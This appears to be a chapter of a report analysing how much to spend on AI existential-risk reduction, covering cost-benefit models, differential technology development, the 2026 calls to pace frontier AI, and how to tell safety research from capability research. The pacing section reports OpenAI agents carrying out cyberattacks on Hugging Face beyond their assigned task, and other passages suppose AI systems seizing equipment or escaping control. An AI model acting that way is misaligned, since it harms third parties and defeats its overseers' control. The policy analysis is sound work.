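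Shulman and Thornley's value for a life and their discount rate are both cautious. With a value of 11.8 million dollars, a discount rate of 3 per cent and the half-point reduction in risk that they consider more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the costs. Their assumption about how much the package would reduce the risk has much weaker support. They ask readers to imagine every version of the world that fits the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains the assumption but isn't evidence for it. At their cautious value and discount rate, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if they had overestimated its effect by a factor of two.

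The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it rests on past events. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at 16 trillion dollars, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth 32 billion dollars a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost. AI disasters have no such record. AI safety research and governance work also make up at most 10 billion of the roughly 320 billion dollars they itemise. To be worth the money at their cautious valuations, that 10 billion would have to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

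### Jones's choice between consumption and safety

Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, applies similar reasoning to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He notes that during the pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) through reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade or two, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones treats this comparison as only suggestive. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount.

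His model has one representative person, who divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*, meaning anything that lowers the risk that AI kills everyone. At the end of the period the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it for coming later. Future generations don't appear. Spending on mitigation reaches its best level when one more dollar would cost as much in lost consumption as it would bring in extra chance of survival. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, that condition becomes

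*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, so that 1 per cent more spending would lower a risk of 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. He takes 1 per cent as the risk. For the value of life he divides 10 million dollars by yearly consumption of 56,000 dollars a person, which gives about 180 years of consumption. The rough result is

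0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

or about 550 billion dollars a year for the United States.

If effectiveness is ten times lower, the same calculation gives 0.001 × 1% × 180 = 0.18 per cent, or about 56 billion dollars. A tenfold cut in either of the other factors would reduce the result by the same amount. But the highest official value of life is less than two and a half times the lowest, and many published estimates of the risk are above 1 per cent. For effectiveness, Jones says only that 0.01 seems plausible. The true effectiveness could be close to zero if nobody knows which research would help, and it could be negative if research meant to improve safety also made dangerous systems arrive sooner.

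### The calibrated model

For more exact results, Jones specifies how spending lowers the risk. In his baseline the danger lies ten years ahead and stands at 1 per cent, of which money can remove at most half. Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If *z* is the total spent over the decade, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^*z*.

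The best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Effectiveness at this optimum is 0.275, more than 27 times the figure in the rough calculation, so the optimal spending is much higher. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
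|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger lies twenty years ahead | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 per cent and a value of life between 5 and 15 million dollars. The best spending level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. The best level is zero when the benefit of even the first dollar is less than its cost. This happens if mitigation is five times less effective than in the baseline, or if the risk is 0.1 per cent and the other baseline inputs are unchanged. With mitigation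 ten times less effective, the rough calculation still gives 0.18 per cent of GDP, but the full model gives zero.

The random draws can't make up for missing evidence about effectiveness. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate somewhere between 0 and 99 per cent of the removable risk, with every share in that range equally likely. This gives odds of about nine to one that the share is above a tenth, and nothing in the history of AI safety research establishes such odds.

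These detailed figures come from the working version of March 2025. Jones published the chapter later that year in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Its abstract repeats the pandemic comparison, the value of 10 million dollars and the main conclusion, that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers. It omits the 15.8 per cent figure and the simulated average. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, Jones was still citing an average slightly above 8 per cent in January 2026, with about a third of the runs at zero.

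### An inconsistency in the large figures

The baseline's numbers are hard to reconcile with spending 15.8 per cent of GDP. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At 10 million dollars a life, that reduction is worth 25,000 dollars to each American, while a year's GDP is about 86,000 dollars a person. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, return only about 40 cents each. Yet the supposed optimum costs each person some 136,000 dollars over the decade for a reduction of a third of a percentage point, worth about 33,000 dollars.

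The discrepancy appears to come from the units. Jones calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending, but his condition for the optimum weighs that benefit against only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption count, the best spending in the baseline is zero. The rough result also drops to 0.18 per cent a year if the spending must last ten years.

Large spending can still be justified if the risk is higher. At a risk of 5 per cent, with the other baseline values unchanged and all ten years of costs included, the first dollar returns about two dollars and the optimal level of spending is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. The argument from people alive today therefore depends more heavily on high estimates of the risk or of the spending's effectiveness than the published conclusion implies.

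A simpler comparison shows how much the case for spending depends on its effectiveness. At 10 million dollars a life, spending a billion dollars must save 100 American lives to break even. In a population of 340 million, that means lowering each person's chance of death by about 1 in 3.4 million. The table compares three assumptions from the literature with that threshold, without discounting.

| Source of the assumption | Fall in risk from $1 billion | American lives saved | Value at $10 million each |
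|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline, first billion spent | 1 in 9 million | 38 | $0.4 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, average over the whole package | 1 in 400,000 | 450 | $4.5 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | 3,400 | $34 billion |

The two assumptions cover slightly different things. Shulman and Thornley's covers several hazards and includes catastrophes that some people would survive, while Greaves and MacAskill's covers the whole of the coming century, so a regulator would discount much of the benefit. Even so, the assumptions differ by a factor of about 90, and the break-even point lies between them. Anyone who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's guess has a good reason to fund AI safety even if they don't care about future generations.

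In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) built a separate model in which a planner acts for all of humankind. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a low risk of extinction, and may prefer not to develop the most powerful AI if the risk can't be reduced to zero. They infer that the world invests far too little in AI safety research. But the planner's high willingness to pay for safety doesn't establish that more research would make AI safer.

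### What the expert surveys can support

Estimates of the probability of extinction come mainly from surveys of people who work on AI. In the largest survey Jones cites, the median researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, and the average answer was above 10 per cent. Jones uses a baseline of 1 per cent, well below these figures, to be conservative. But once his costs cover the whole decade, his other baseline assumptions support some spending if the risk is 5 per cent and none if it is 1 per cent.

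In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives several reasons for caution about the survey: overconfidence, the effects of wording, the influence of vivid examples, and the tendency to shift very low and very high probabilities towards the middle. This last bias matters a good deal here, because a person who thinks extinction very unlikely may write down 1 or 5 per cent when a considered answer would be 0.01 per cent. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, who complained that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Shulman and Thornley concede that answers to a similar earlier survey changed implausibly after minor changes in wording.

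None of this shows that the risk is low. Among people whose careers depend on AI, the biases could hide a higher figure as easily as a lower one, and a researcher can understand a technology well without being able to forecast its effect on humanity. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects instead that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them.

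Lashkari asks whether society should use a single probability. Under one alternative, a planner considers a range of probabilities and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case. The planner would spend heavily if the range includes a high risk that money can reduce. But if the range also includes the possibility that money achieves nothing, the worst case may be that people give up part of their income and die anyway, and the planner would then spend less.

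### From one life to everyone's

Regulators usually estimate the value of a statistical life from yearly risks of around 1 in 10,000. Jones applies this value to a risk of 1 in 100, which implies that people would pay more than a year's income to avoid it. Many people don't have that much to give, and each additional dollar they give up hurts more than the last. Shulman and Thornley stay closer to the evidence because their package changes each American's risk over a decade by about 1 in 1,800.

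The method also treats extinction as the sum of separate deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that this has precedents but doubts that it reflects what societies are willing to pay. She tests it on asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her rough estimate, the United States spent at most 3 billion dollars to lower the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. That reduction saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at about 750,000 dollars each, a tenth of the 7.5 million dollars she takes as Jones's benchmark. If 750,000 dollars is the right value, the rough result of 1.8 per cent of GDP falls to 0.13 per cent.

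Government spending may not match what citizens want. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which only 9 per cent of American adults thought that NASA shouldn't defend against asteroids. People may value survival highly and still find it hard to judge whether a programme against a very small risk has enough money. She expects the judgement to be harder for AI, since the probability of an AI disaster is a matter of opinion, whereas astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path.

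### Who pays and who benefits

Chevalier points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing, so each country has a reason to wait for the others. She adds that if rich countries slow their own AI development, poorer ones that want the economic gains may speed theirs up, and the danger would return.

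The result of a cost-benefit test can depend on how many people are counted. In Jones's baseline, the first billion dollars saves about 38 American lives in expectation, too few to justify the cost. But the same fall in risk would save about 900 people worldwide, and the spending would pass if an average life were worth more than $1.1 million. Similarly, Shulman and Thornley describe a trillion-dollar measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile, even on self-interested grounds, for a coalition of countries that shared the bill.

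AI companies are in much the same position. Gilson reports that Jones calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company may believe that racing is dangerous and still race, because its rivals will go ahead anyway and it thinks it is more careful than they are. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

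### Mitigation is wider than research

Jones defends spending 1 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk by any means, and only some of those means are AI research. His slides mention slowing development and concentrating on narrow uses of AI such as medicine. A government could accept his conclusion and spend most of the money on inspectors, secure data centres or compensation for companies that delay a release.

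Lashkari contrasts this with the pandemic, in which the deaths and the costs of preventing them were fairly clear. Most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast it develops, so their drawbacks include delaying or losing some of AI's benefits. He also compares the proposed sums with US spending on limiting climate change, a threat whose causes and likely course are better understood. He puts that spending at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP.

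Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models some of these losses. An AI company in the model has a fixed stock of computing power at any moment, so it must take extra capacity for safety research either from its customers, who lose services, or from capability research, which delays better systems. In one scenario, which starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, taking the capacity from customers lowers the chance to 14 per cent, but customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would otherwise receive during the period of rapid progress. Gan presents these figures as the results of assumed risks, not as estimates of the real ones.

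This kind of argument gives almost no support to applications meant for the distant future. American regulators discount later benefits, so a benefit that arrives in a century counts for about a nineteenth of its full value at 3 per cent a year, and less than an eight-hundredth at 7 per cent. AI for settling space would save hardly anyone now alive, so it would fail the test even if it worked perfectly.

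Shulman and Thornley see the same difficulty with refuges, shelters from which a small group of survivors could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. A refuge would save few of the people alive today, however much it improved humanity's prospects. They suggest that governments should also count what citizens would pay for the sake of their moral beliefs. If every American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually for such projects. However, advocates would first have to persuade citizens to care about people who may live centuries from now.

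## Developing protective technology before dangerous technology

How much research helps against a catastrophe depends partly on when its results arrive. A vaccine against an engineered virus does far more good if doctors have it before the virus spreads than if they get it a year later. Advocates of a strategy called differential technology development want to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first.

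### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

Bostrom proposed the strategy in 2002 because he doubted that bans would work. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, since many independent powers could pursue it and nobody could watch them all. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer can tolerate a little cheating, but a ban on self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere would have to be perfect, because a single breach might be enough to destroy it. People have some power over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over their order, so Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological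 weapons as long as possible.

His proposal included delay from the start. He imagined a laboratory that has just learned to assemble objects atom by atom, at a time when destructive replicators are much easier to build than defences against them. He thought states should then stop the technology from spreading until defences were in place, and use pre-emptive force against a country that refused to cooperate.

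Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a tool for innovation policy. They take as a precedent climate policy, which promotes low-emission technologies to limit the harm from older ones. They ask funders and regulators to look across a portfolio of technologies for cases where changing their relative timing would lower a specific risk. Three kinds of technology may deserve to come first. Defensive technologies, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus, limit the harm that another technology does. Safety technologies make the hazardous technology less dangerous. Substitutes, such as solar farms in place of coal plants, give similar benefits at lower risk. When they announced the paper, they also saw merit in defining technology broadly enough to include methods and the design of institutions. They renamed the approach in the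 peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, adds a political condition in *d/acc*. He advocates "defensive acceleration", which favours technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority, because he worries that the authority may become the danger. Secret vaccine research in a government laboratory could count as differential technology development, but it would fit badly with Buterin's version, since he objects to closed research in biotechnology.

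He also distinguishes his position from general acceleration, the view that faster progress in all technology is good. He argues that where attack is easier than defence, speeding everything up leaves people in constant danger of a catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who takes permanent control. He objects to slowing technology down because delay forfeits large benefits and is unstable, since whoever cheats gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, and cites nuclear non-proliferation so far as an example.

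The criticism Buterin found most compelling, from people who work on AI safety, was that there may be no time to build good defences if AI matches human abilities in three years and far exceeds them three years later. In reply, he suggests making people legally liable for the damage their AI systems do. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would run only while three international bodies sent fresh digital signatures every week. The signatures would authorise every chip or none, so the bodies could not favour one company. However, because they could switch off most of the world's computing power, they would be a central authority of the kind he distrusts. He tries to limit their control by exempting consumer hardware and requiring that at least one of the three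 have no military ties.

### Why a few months could matter

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the research organisation Forethought applies this strategy to AI itself. It wants people to speed up the development of forecasting and fact-checking tools that help societies see dangers coming, tools for negotiating agreements and verifying treaties, and tools against particular hazards, such as systems that automate safety research. Most of these will probably appear anyway as AI improves. Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, and thinks it might arrive only weeks or months sooner if the commercial rewards are obvious, but many months or even years sooner if they are not.

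Forethought argues that even small speed-ups to protective technology can matter because AI is changing so fast. A few months may separate one level of capability from the next, so a short speed-up may let a remedy arrive before the danger it addresses. For example, if AI systems can automate safety research early enough relative to capability research, safety techniques might keep pace with increasingly complex systems.

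An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in month 24 and protection against it in month 30, and each unprotected month carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe during the six-month gap is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%.

If a research programme delivers the protection four months sooner, two unprotected months remain and the chance falls to 2.0 per cent. But the same work might also bring the danger forward. If the danger arrives one month sooner, three months are unprotected and the chance is 3.0 per cent. If it arrives four months sooner, the gap is six months again and the programme has not reduced the chance.

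One per cent a month is a very high risk, more than 11 per cent a year. At a hundredth of that rate, a four-month speed-up would reduce the total risk only from 0.06 to 0.02 per cent. The value of a speed-up also depends on which technology arrives first. If the protection were already due in month 20, getting it in month 16 would not reduce this risk.

In its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought explains why it prefers speeding up protective technologies to slowing down dangerous ones. A group that wants a better negotiation tool can build one without anyone's agreement, but a developer who abandons a dangerous project achieves little if a competitor takes it up. Forethought therefore thinks delay will more often need consensus. It also expects speeding up useful tools to attract broad support, whereas slowing a technology down sets advocates against people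 who are earnestly trying to build it. Forethought still thinks some efforts should go to slowing risky developments, but it considers this work less promising and less neglected. It judges, without a formal calculation, that roughly 30 per cent of the people who work on existential risk should focus on protective applications now, and that more than half could make sense later.

One group acting alone is more likely to succeed at inventing a protective tool than at protecting the world with it. A company can, on its own, write software to verify a treaty, but the software will achieve nothing until rival governments agree to be inspected. Not needing permission also has a disadvantage, because if ten groups consider building a risky tool and nine decide against it, the most optimistic group can still go ahead.

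### Telling protection from danger

The strategy requires foreseeing what a technology will do and being able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are "sometimes viable". Climate policy is a favourable precedent because scientists understood the harm from greenhouse gases well before most governments began to subsidise substitutes. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the harm that future AI systems or engineered organisms might do.

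Some technologies help attackers and defenders alike. Bostrom considered such a development neutral for security if it helped both equally, unless it came from countries "we identify as responsible", in which case he thought it helpful. But rival powers each consider themselves responsible, so they could all use this exception to justify the same weapons research.

Forethought sees possible harm in some of the tools it recommends. Better coordination tools could help a small group take power and keep it. Software for making binding commitments could help extortionists by making them unable to back down from their threats. It could also commit humanity to permanent choices before people are wise enough to make them. Some scientists defend experiments that give viruses new abilities as preparation for future outbreaks. Buterin mentions the possibility that COVID-19 came from government-funded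 experiments of this kind, but the pandemic's origin remains in dispute.

A programme can survive a fair number of such mistakes. Suppose that in the invented example it has a 70 per cent chance of bringing the protection forward by four months and a 30 per cent chance of bringing the danger forward by four months instead. The second outcome would leave ten unprotected months and a 9.6 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the overall chance is

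(0.7 × 2.0%) + (0.3 × 9.6%) ≈ 4.3%,

which is still better than 5.9 per cent. At even odds it is about 5.8 per cent, and almost all of the benefit has gone. People who choose projects therefore don't need to be certain which technologies are protective, but they do need to be right clearly more often than wrong.

### Getting protection into use

Protective technology reduces risk only once people use it. If people take six months to adopt the protection in the example after researchers finish it, the gap lasts twelve months and the chance of catastrophe is 11.4 per cent. Finishing the research four months sooner would lower that to 7.7 per cent. Eliminating the delay in adoption would lower it to 5.9 per cent, so here adoption deserves more attention than research. Forethought similarly recommends working on user interfaces, trust and other barriers to adoption as well as on AI models.

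Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that fades within two months. The virus spreads poorly because buildings already filter their air and about 60 per cent of people wear masks when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected. This outcome depends on millions of people having bought filters and testers beforehand, when a pandemic seemed unlikely, and not on a scientific breakthrough during the outbreak. For AI, Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to install better security before anything went wrong.

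Protection may also be incomplete. If it removes only four-fifths of the danger in the example, a risk of 0.2 per cent a month remains. This adds up to as much risk after thirty months as the original six-month gap, and to about 21 per cent after ten years. If the danger is long-lasting, it may be better to wait for an effective defence than to deploy a weak one quickly, unless the weak one can be improved later.

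### What the market would supply anyway

If companies would have built the same tool a few weeks later, a donor who pays for it gains only those weeks. Forethought accepts that this will often be a problem. Investors may already have taken the best opportunities, and a donor's money may replace money they would have spent anyway. Work that is expensive today may become cheap once AI can do it. New methods can make old work useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

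If competing investment reduces the programme's effect in the example from four months to one, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 5.9 to 4.9 per cent. Forethought replies that markets may take a year or two to adjust, and that even a temporary lead can be valuable if it comes at a crucial time. It recommends choosing tools that companies have little commercial incentive to build, as well as work that will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments that take a fixed amount of time. High-quality datasets are also less likely to become obsolete than software written for one model.

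This advice can conflict with the need for wide adoption. Buterin notes that many protective technologies also make ordinary life better. Solar panels and batteries, for instance, provide clean power and keep homes running when the grid fails. People will buy such products even if they aren't worried about catastrophe, which helps adoption but leaves less for a donor to add. By contrast, a donor may greatly speed up the development of a tool that only matters in a disaster, then find that nobody wants to pay to install it.

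### Speeding up AI as a whole

Work on protective applications could also speed up AI in general, which would lead to dangerous capabilities sooner. Forethought thinks this effect is very small for a tool such as automated negotiation. Success might attract investment to AI, but the project would also draw talented people away from research more central to AI progress.

Automating research is different, because methods that help an AI system do research in one field may help it in others. Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the application sooner against the benefit of the extra time to prepare if nobody pursued it. It says any harm from faster progress should count against pursuing the application, but that even people who are very worried about faster progress should sometimes accept that harm. This is reasonable, but Forethought gives no figure for the size of the effect. Automated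 safety research is among the applications Forethought hopes will help most, and among those most likely to have this side effect. In the invented example, bringing the danger forward by one month cancels about a quarter of the programme's benefit, and the world also has one month less to prepare for every other danger from AI.

### AI as both threat and tool

A slower approach to advanced AI leaves more time to make it safe but also delays any help it could give against other threats. In 2002 Bostrom favoured reaching superintelligence early. He thought people would have to face its dangers at some point, whereas its advice could reduce many other risks. If superintelligence came before nanotechnology, it could shorten the time between the arrival of dangerous self-replicating machines and adequate defences against them, but nanotechnology that came first would do little to make superintelligence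 safer.

Owe and Baum call this dual role of AI a significant dilemma, so they want to gain time by first reducing the other threats with existing AI and other methods.

Ord's estimates put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10 per cent and leave about 7 per cent from other sources, or roughly 0.07 per cent a year. Even if advanced AI would remove every other hazard on arrival, delaying it by a year would add only about 0.07 percentage points of risk. The delay would reduce overall risk if it lowered the risk from AI to below 9.93 per cent. On these figures, other existential threats are a weak reason to hurry. But the figures are one philosopher's judgement, and someone who puts the risk from AI at only 0.1 per cent would reach the opposite conclusion, since two years of waiting would add more risk than AI poses. The comparison also ignores the ordinary benefits of earlier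 AI, such as cures for disease.

Gaining time in this way therefore has limited value on Ord's estimates. If near-term AI halved the other hazards, a year's delay would add 0.035 points of risk instead of 0.07. That could be an excellent result in itself, but it would hardly change the case for waiting. It also wouldn't slow a company racing for profit or a government racing for military advantage. Owe and Baum acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the extra time. They also discuss a proposal for a moderately powerful AI "nanny" that would protect humanity while people decided what to do next, and warn that a badly designed one could itself lead to global catastrophe.

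### The calls of 2026 to pace the frontier

A more direct way to gain time is for the developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They want the United States to support an international effort to develop such tools. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem that no company can risk slowing down alone.

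Some protective technologies could also make it easier to arrange a delay in developing dangerous ones. Countries that agreed to limit AI development would need ways to check that others were complying, and Forethought includes AI systems for verifying treaties among the applications it wants developed sooner.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the employees. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face that went beyond their assigned task. Amodei believes that an extra year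 or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on making AI systems reliably follow human values.

Dario Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He does not want companies to stop training models. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a follow-up in which Amodei sets out principles for legislation. One is a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without people. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out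 well if everyone does their job.

In the invented example, moving the danger from month 24 to month 28 lowers the chance of catastrophe to 2.0 per cent, as does speeding up the protection by four months. Pacing doesn't require anyone to know in advance which protective technology will work, but others may not slow down. Suppose the leading companies postpone the dangerous capability by a year, to month 36, but a rival outside the agreement reaches it in month 26. The world is then unprotected for four months instead of six, and the chance of catastrophe is 3.9 per cent.

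Amodei proposes to solve this problem by keeping China behind. He supports restricting its access to advanced chips and better protecting American models from theft and copying. These measures might preserve the lead that makes a slowdown safe, but they also antagonise the Chinese government, whose cooperation his last step requires. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

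Events in 2026 also show that some kinds of delay need less agreement than Forethought suggests. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials examined its capabilities. One government imposed these delays without its rivals' consent. However, the measures restricted access to models that companies had already built, which is easier than controlling the pace of research.

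### Whether faster progress could be safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell offer an argument against slowing down, which is that faster growth may shorten a dangerous period if humanity has to pass through one anyway. In Aschenbrenner's model of spending on safety, described earlier, people also devote more effort to survival as they grow richer, so faster growth brings that effort forward. The argument depends on some version of the time-of-perils hypothesis, because shortening a dangerous period helps only if a safer one follows.

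Whether the argument applies to AI depends on what determines when protection arrives. The table varies the overall speed of AI progress in the invented example. In one case, all the work on protection speeds up or slows down with AI. In the other, only 12 of the 30 months of work do, and the remaining 18 go to clinical trials, construction and negotiation, which take the same time however fast AI progresses.

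| Speed of AI progress | Danger arrives | Protection arrives, all work tied to AI | Chance of catastrophe | Protection arrives, 18 months fixed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3.0% | Month 24 | 11.4% |
| Unchanged | Month 24 | Month 30 | 5.9% | Month 30 | 5.9% |
| Halved | Month 48 | Month 60 | 11.4% | Month 42 | 0% |

If protection depends entirely on AI progress, doubling the speed of that progress halves the gap between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the protection against it, while slowing down widens the gap. If much of the protective work takes a fixed time, doubling the speed nearly doubles the risk, and halving the speed lets the protection arrive first. Vaccines and international agreements seem closer to the second case. Safety research could fit either. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight",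 which implies that researchers could make much progress without more capable systems. If he is wrong and the most important safety problems appear only in more advanced models, a slowdown would also delay the solutions.

The table also assumes that risk builds up month by month, as it might if many people were able to misuse a dangerous tool. But developers could instead lose control of a new system soon after they first switch it on. Hurrying would not reduce that risk, because they would still have to switch the system on, with less time to prepare.

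## Telling safety research from capability research

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever the use. A change that makes a system safer often makes it more capable too, so a project intended to reduce harm can be both safety and capability research, and people can disagree about whether it lowered the risk. Anyone who wants to prioritize safety research therefore needs a way to tell whether a project reduces danger by more than ordinary progress in AI would. Otherwise a company could relabel its existing work as safety research and claim to have prioritized safety.

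### Which harms count

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three conceptions of the field:

- The Safety Conception includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI.
- The Catastrophic Conception includes only, or mainly, work on catastrophic harm from future systems.
- The Engineering Conception includes work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

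They find that many researchers say they hold the Safety Conception but act on the Catastrophic one, treating work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. They want the field to adopt the Safety Conception in practice. Much of the technical work that everyone accepts as safety research, such as making models resist attacks or interpreting their internal workings, studies existing systems and has no special connection to catastrophe. Some harms of very different size also have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in its training data.

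They also argue that the Catastrophic Conception makes the field worse at reducing harm. Researchers can test existing systems much more easily than future ones, but under this conception they must also claim that their findings will carry over to more advanced systems. If two teams ran the same experiment, only the team that already worried about catastrophe would be likely to make that claim and have its work accepted.

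One objection is that a wider field would neglect catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic harm would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that it would not come first, but they give no estimate, and Greaves and MacAskill's calculations suggest that it would. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are also discussing how to organise a field that aims to reduce every kind of harm. A funder who mainly wants to prevent catastrophe can accept their definition and still choose among the projects it covers. However the field is defined, that funder will have to judge whether each project's findings are likely to apply to more dangerous systems.

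The choice of conception largely determines how much safety research appears to exist. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 AI papers try to reduce some harm from AI, and 20 of those 150 address catastrophe. Safety research then makes up 15 per cent of AI papers on the Safety Conception and 2 per cent on the Catastrophic Conception. Both conceptions classify research by its aim, so neither figure measures how many of the papers reduced any harm.

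### The correlation test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, propose a test that looks at results instead. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. Their test applies to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models, and has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
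2. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, gave each model a single capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

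For *n* models with no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. A correlation this high suggests that developers could expect better safety scores merely from building more capable models. A negative correlation means that the problem gets worse as models improve.

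Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The table gives some of the results for safety benchmarks. A higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising strong AI) | 88.8% |
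| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
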